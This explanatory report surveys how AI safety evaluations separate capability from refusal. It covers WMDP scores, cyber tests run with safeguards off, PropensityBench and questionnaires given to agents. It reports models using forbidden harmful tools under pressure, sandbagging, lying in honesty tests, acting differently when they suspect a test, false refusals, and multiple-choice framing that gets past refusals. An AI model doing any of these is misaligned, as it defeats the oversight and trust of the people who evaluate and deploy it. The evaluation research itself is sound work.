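
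The effect of shifting the threshold also depends on the mix of requests. On the 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would add about 45 warranted refusals and 7 false ones. Among a million requests of which 1,000 were unsafe, the same switch would add about 75 warranted refusals and nearly 28,000 false ones. The last figure overstates the number of false refusals in ordinary use, because XSTest's safe requests resemble unsafe ones and most everyday requests do not.

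The choice of safe requests in a test can matter just as much. In Weidener and colleagues' study, the four Claude models together refused 10% of safe requests about predicting protein structures, but 100% of those about making proteins more stable. A benchmark with more requests about protein stability would give these models a lower d′.

Averages can also hide the most serious failures, because the hit rate gives equal weight to a request for an insulting joke and a request for instructions to make a weapon. A model could have a high d′ and still comply with some of the most dangerous requests, so an evaluator should report hit rates separately for each type of harm.

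A model may also refuse more readily when it thinks it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking a model's remarks that it is being tested to more refusals. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that, on 55 selected prompts, one model refused 80% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test of its safety and 35% when it mentioned no test. This correlation does not prove that the suspicion caused the refusals.

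## Testing for dangerous knowledge when a model may refuse

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines harmful requests, but not what it could tell someone who got past its refusals. To find out what it knows, evaluators ask about subjects such as virology, chemical weapons and computer intrusion, where models are especially likely to refuse.

Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 such questions with short written answers. They first answer as they would for an ordinary user, then take the test again in a way that prevents them from refusing.

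| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Refused | Right when unable to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 180 | 70 | 50 | 700 | 600 |
| Model G | 180 | 620 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Model H | 580 | 320 | 100 | 0 | 600 |

An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers gives F and G the same score, 18%, although F knows three times as much. Using only the last column gives F and H the same score, 60%. That score fairly measures what they know, but F refuses 70% of the questions when asked openly and H refuses none, so it doesn't measure whether F's safeguards work.

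Leaving out the refused questions gives a good estimate of what a model knows only if it knows about as much on those questions as on the rest. F would get 190 of the other 300 right if it had to answer them all, or 63%, which is close to its true 60%. The condition may hold for refusals, since a dangerous question isn't necessarily a hard one, but it often doesn't hold for abstentions.

### The same questions with and without options

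In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). This test of hazardous knowledge has 3,668 four-option questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

In the multiple-choice version, the researchers told the model to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. For the open version, they removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that didn't make sense without them. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

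Llama refused in 10.1% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in 1.3%. When given answer options, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts. They also chose the right option about as often on questions they had refused in the open-ended version as on the others. Refusal therefore did not indicate ignorance in these two models, and counting refusals as wrong answers would have understated what they knew.

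The evidence is weaker for Qwen because the analysis covers only 67 of the questions it refused. It got 40 of them (60%) right, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones. The comparison measures knowledge only by multiple-choice answers, and a model that can pick the right option can't always write the answer unaided.

The missing refusals depend on the instruction to reply with only a letter, not just on the answer options. Epifantsev and colleagues varied the prompt on 154 questions that Llama usually refused when asked openly but answered correctly in the multiple-choice version. They measured the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", which was the first word of 99.5% of its open refusals and 1.7% of its other open replies. With the options but no instruction about the reply format, that probability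 was about 0.5. Adding the letter-only instruction lowered it to about 0.05. Two evaluators could get very different refusal rates from the same model and multiple-choice questions if only one of them included that instruction.

Forced choices can also bypass a safeguard. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who rewrote harmful requests as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. Across 14 models, this led to more frequent violations of the developers' policies. A near-zero refusal rate on WMDP is less alarming, because a user who can already list four options that include the right answer learns less from the model than one who starts with nothing.

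### Testing with the safeguards off

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model can break into a computer network. That takes many steps, and the model might refuse at any of them. To avoid refusals, evaluators can test a version without safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters around the model or supply a version that never had refusal training. If the model is open-weight, anyone can train it further to remove its refusals. An altered version may differ from the public one in other ways too, so evaluators need to say which version they tested.

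In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. The models tried to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because the safeguards were off, Sol's failure is better evidence of a lack of ability than the same failure by its public version would be.

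AISI acknowledges that the Astra results don't show what the public can do with these models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both problems made the network easier to break into, so they affect the capability result itself.

OpenAI's own risk threshold also concerns capability alone. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model that could do this but always refused would still reach the threshold. Refusals get a figure of their own. OpenAI reports how often its models refused in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The outside evaluator Irregular's *Assessing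 GPT-6 Astra* provides capability scores for the same two models, from a set of security challenges on real software and hardware called FrontierCyber:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Succeeded, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Succeeded, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Succeeded, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |

Astra is both more capable than Sol and more likely to refuse. Suppose these success rates reflect what the models can do when they don't refuse, and an evaluator then repeated the easy challenges on versions that refused as often as in the jailbreak tests. Sol would attempt 41% of the challenges and succeed on 14% of those, for a score of 5.7%. Astra would attempt 8.5% and succeed on 63% of those, for a score of 5.4%. The two scores would be nearly equal, even though Astra's success rate without refusals is more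 than four times Sol's. On the medium and hard challenges, Astra would score less than half as high as Sol. Actual refusal rates on these challenges would differ, since the jailbreak tests used other requests, but a developer who relied on such scores could miss a large jump in capability.

### Capability and propensity in Meta's report

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has separate sections for what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Code World Model (CWM) is an open model with 32 billion parameters that specializes in programming. Before releasing it, Meta compared it with three other open models. These are the results on WMDP:

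| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Chemistry | Highest refusal rate on the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 63.6% | 78.1% | 64.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 83.2% | 65.9% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Publishing the refusal rates lets readers check how much refusals could have changed the scores. Even if gpt-oss-120b had correctly answered every chemistry question it refused, its score would have risen only to 75.0%, below Llama's 76.5%. But these rates come from multiple-choice questions, which suppressed refusals in the other study, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to open requests.

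Refusals were harder to count when the models had to carry out tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on solving a challenge instead of attempting it. Meta calls these replies possible "soft refusals" and thinks they may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest challenges. The other three models each solved only one of those eight challenges (12.5%), so the difference could easily be chance.

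Cybench also shows that a knowledge score is a poor substitute for a test of skill. Llama scored highest on WMDP's cybersecurity questions but solved the fewest Cybench challenges, with seven. gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on WMDP and solved the most, with 11.

Meta did not test versions of CWM retrained to remove refusals or add harmful skills, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a significant gap for an open model because anyone who downloads it can retrain it or share a retrained copy. CWM rarely refused to answer on the question tests, so removing its refusals would probably not have raised those scores much, though training it on harmful tasks might have.

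For propensity, Meta reports results from MASK, an honesty test with 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it knows. Meta counted a reply as honest if it matched what the model knows or if the model evaded the question. This score also depends on how readily a model answers, because a model that evaded every question would be scored as perfectly honest.

In 387 scenarios, CWM gave 92 honest answers, 237 lies and 58 evasions, for an honesty score of 39%. Only 28% of the replies in which it took a position were honest. When Meta added a prompt telling CWM to reason about conflicts between its instructions and its knowledge, the score rose to 55%. The honest share of replies that took a position also rose, to 46%, so the improvement did not come only from more evasion.

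Honesty under pressure is also a different tendency from willingness to help with a weapon. Meta tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction too, but left out the results because it considered the methods too immature to interpret. Its conclusion that CWM adds no serious new risk is therefore based on the capability tests, in which CWM mostly performed no better than models anyone could already download.

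### Limited capability in a safety argument

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, because it wouldn't try, or because somebody would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three arguments to assess whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment in most situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent harm in many of the remaining cases.

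METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

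The reason a model is low-risk matters because capability can rise quickly from one model to the next. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model could cause a disaster, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.5%. If the next model could certainly cause the disaster and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. A developer who has relied on limited capability then needs much better evidence about the other two probabilities.

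An argument from limited capability needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but a test more naturally gives a lower limit. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, whereas a failure may reflect a lack of ability, a refusal or a poor prompt. Even a high score may not set an upper limit if the test has too few hard tasks. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities from the results. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

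Anthropic's report covers Mythos 5, and the margin may already have been narrowing by then. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

### What models do with a forbidden tool

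If limited capability is no longer enough to argue that a model is safe, evaluators need to know what the model would do with dangerous abilities. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models simulated tools that stand in for those abilities. For example, a model can be tested on whether it chooses to use a tool that supposedly makes a pathogen more dangerous, even if it doesn't know how to do that itself.

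The benchmark has 979 scenarios in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources). Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the model is told that it did not cause the error.

The model then receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish. Each scenario has six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tests. The score is the share of tests in which the model uses the forbidden tool at least once. In a variant, the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name, although the warning about its effects stays the same. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

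| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude. The effect of the tool's name suggests that some models, especially o4-mini, reacted more to alarming words than to the described consequences.

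Part of the increase under pressure may come from the extra turns. A model has up to 12 turns without pressure and up to 156 in the full test, and using the forbidden tool once is enough to fail. But for some models, more than 90% of failures came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests the messages themselves had an effect.

The design doesn't completely separate propensity from capability, either. The permitted tool may require the model to gather information first, while the forbidden one needs no input, so a less skilled model might choose the forbidden tool because it is easier to use. Doing nothing also earns a perfect score. GPT-4o gave up on the task at about half of the pressure levels, which is reasonable here but could be a fault in a test where a safe solution existed.

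Sehwag and colleagues conclude that propensity is largely unrelated to general capability, because propensity scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with the models' ratings on a site where users compare replies. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current models.

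### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. Such questionnaires take much less work, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that they do not show how AI agents will behave. An agent is a language model inside software, called a scaffold, that supplies the model with information and carries out its commands.

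They point to four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire usually highlights the moral issue, while an agent may have to notice it among hundreds of emails and files. A questionnaire often lists the possible actions, while an agent can combine many small steps that each look harmless. An agent also acts over a long period and adapts to the results. The scaffold changes how the model plans and what it remembers.

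Some of the cited evidence compares the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use a forbidden tool. The models said no in more than 99% of scenarios on average, yet they used the tool in 46.9% of tests under pressure. This gap is not direct evidence that models mispredict their own behaviour, because the question was about the rules. A model could know that an action is forbidden and still correctly predict that it would take it.

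Questionnaires may still work for chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept this for well-designed questionnaires about specific, narrow risks, and it is consistent with Gondil's finding that models can predict their own refusals in conversation fairly well. A questionnaire could also rank models correctly even if it gets their rates of bad behaviour wrong, but whoever uses it would have to show that it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who describe their own evidence as preliminary, suggest checking this by giving the questionnaire to models trained to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether it detects that tendency.

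Picking the ethical option in a story is only indirect evidence of how a model will behave in future. This criticism doesn't apply to the WMDP benchmark when evaluators use it to measure knowledge, because picking the right answer about a pathogen is direct evidence that the model knows the answer.

### Low scores on purpose

A model might also give wrong answers deliberately to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

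None of the methods for measuring knowledge can distinguish deliberate mistakes from ignorance on its own, because they all treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model doesn't know the right one. A forced pass makes the model answer but can't make it answer honestly. The correction for guessing would subtract points for the deliberate mistakes. Signal detection theory and the accuracy curve both start by sorting answers into right and wrong. The invariance check doesn't help, because a model that hides the same knowledge under every prompt produces a stable estimate.

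A score far below chance would be suspicious, since a model usually needs some knowledge to avoid the right answers. But false beliefs can also push a score below chance, and a score near 25% on a four-option test could reflect either ignorance or hidden knowledge. The evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside the test, such as the trend across earlier models or the model's performance on harmless tasks that require similar knowledge. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

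### What to report

An evaluator could report model F's results like this:

| Item | Model F | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge when forced to answer | 60% | How the evaluator ruled out refusals, and how many remained |
| Refusal rate when asked openly | 70% | Whether partial and "soft" refusals count |
| Abstention rate when asked openly | 5% | How the evaluator told abstentions from refusals |
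| Format | Short written answers | The full prompts, including any instruction about how to reply |
| Model version | Public release for the open questions, and the same release with its filters off for the forced ones | The release date, the safeguards in use and any further training |
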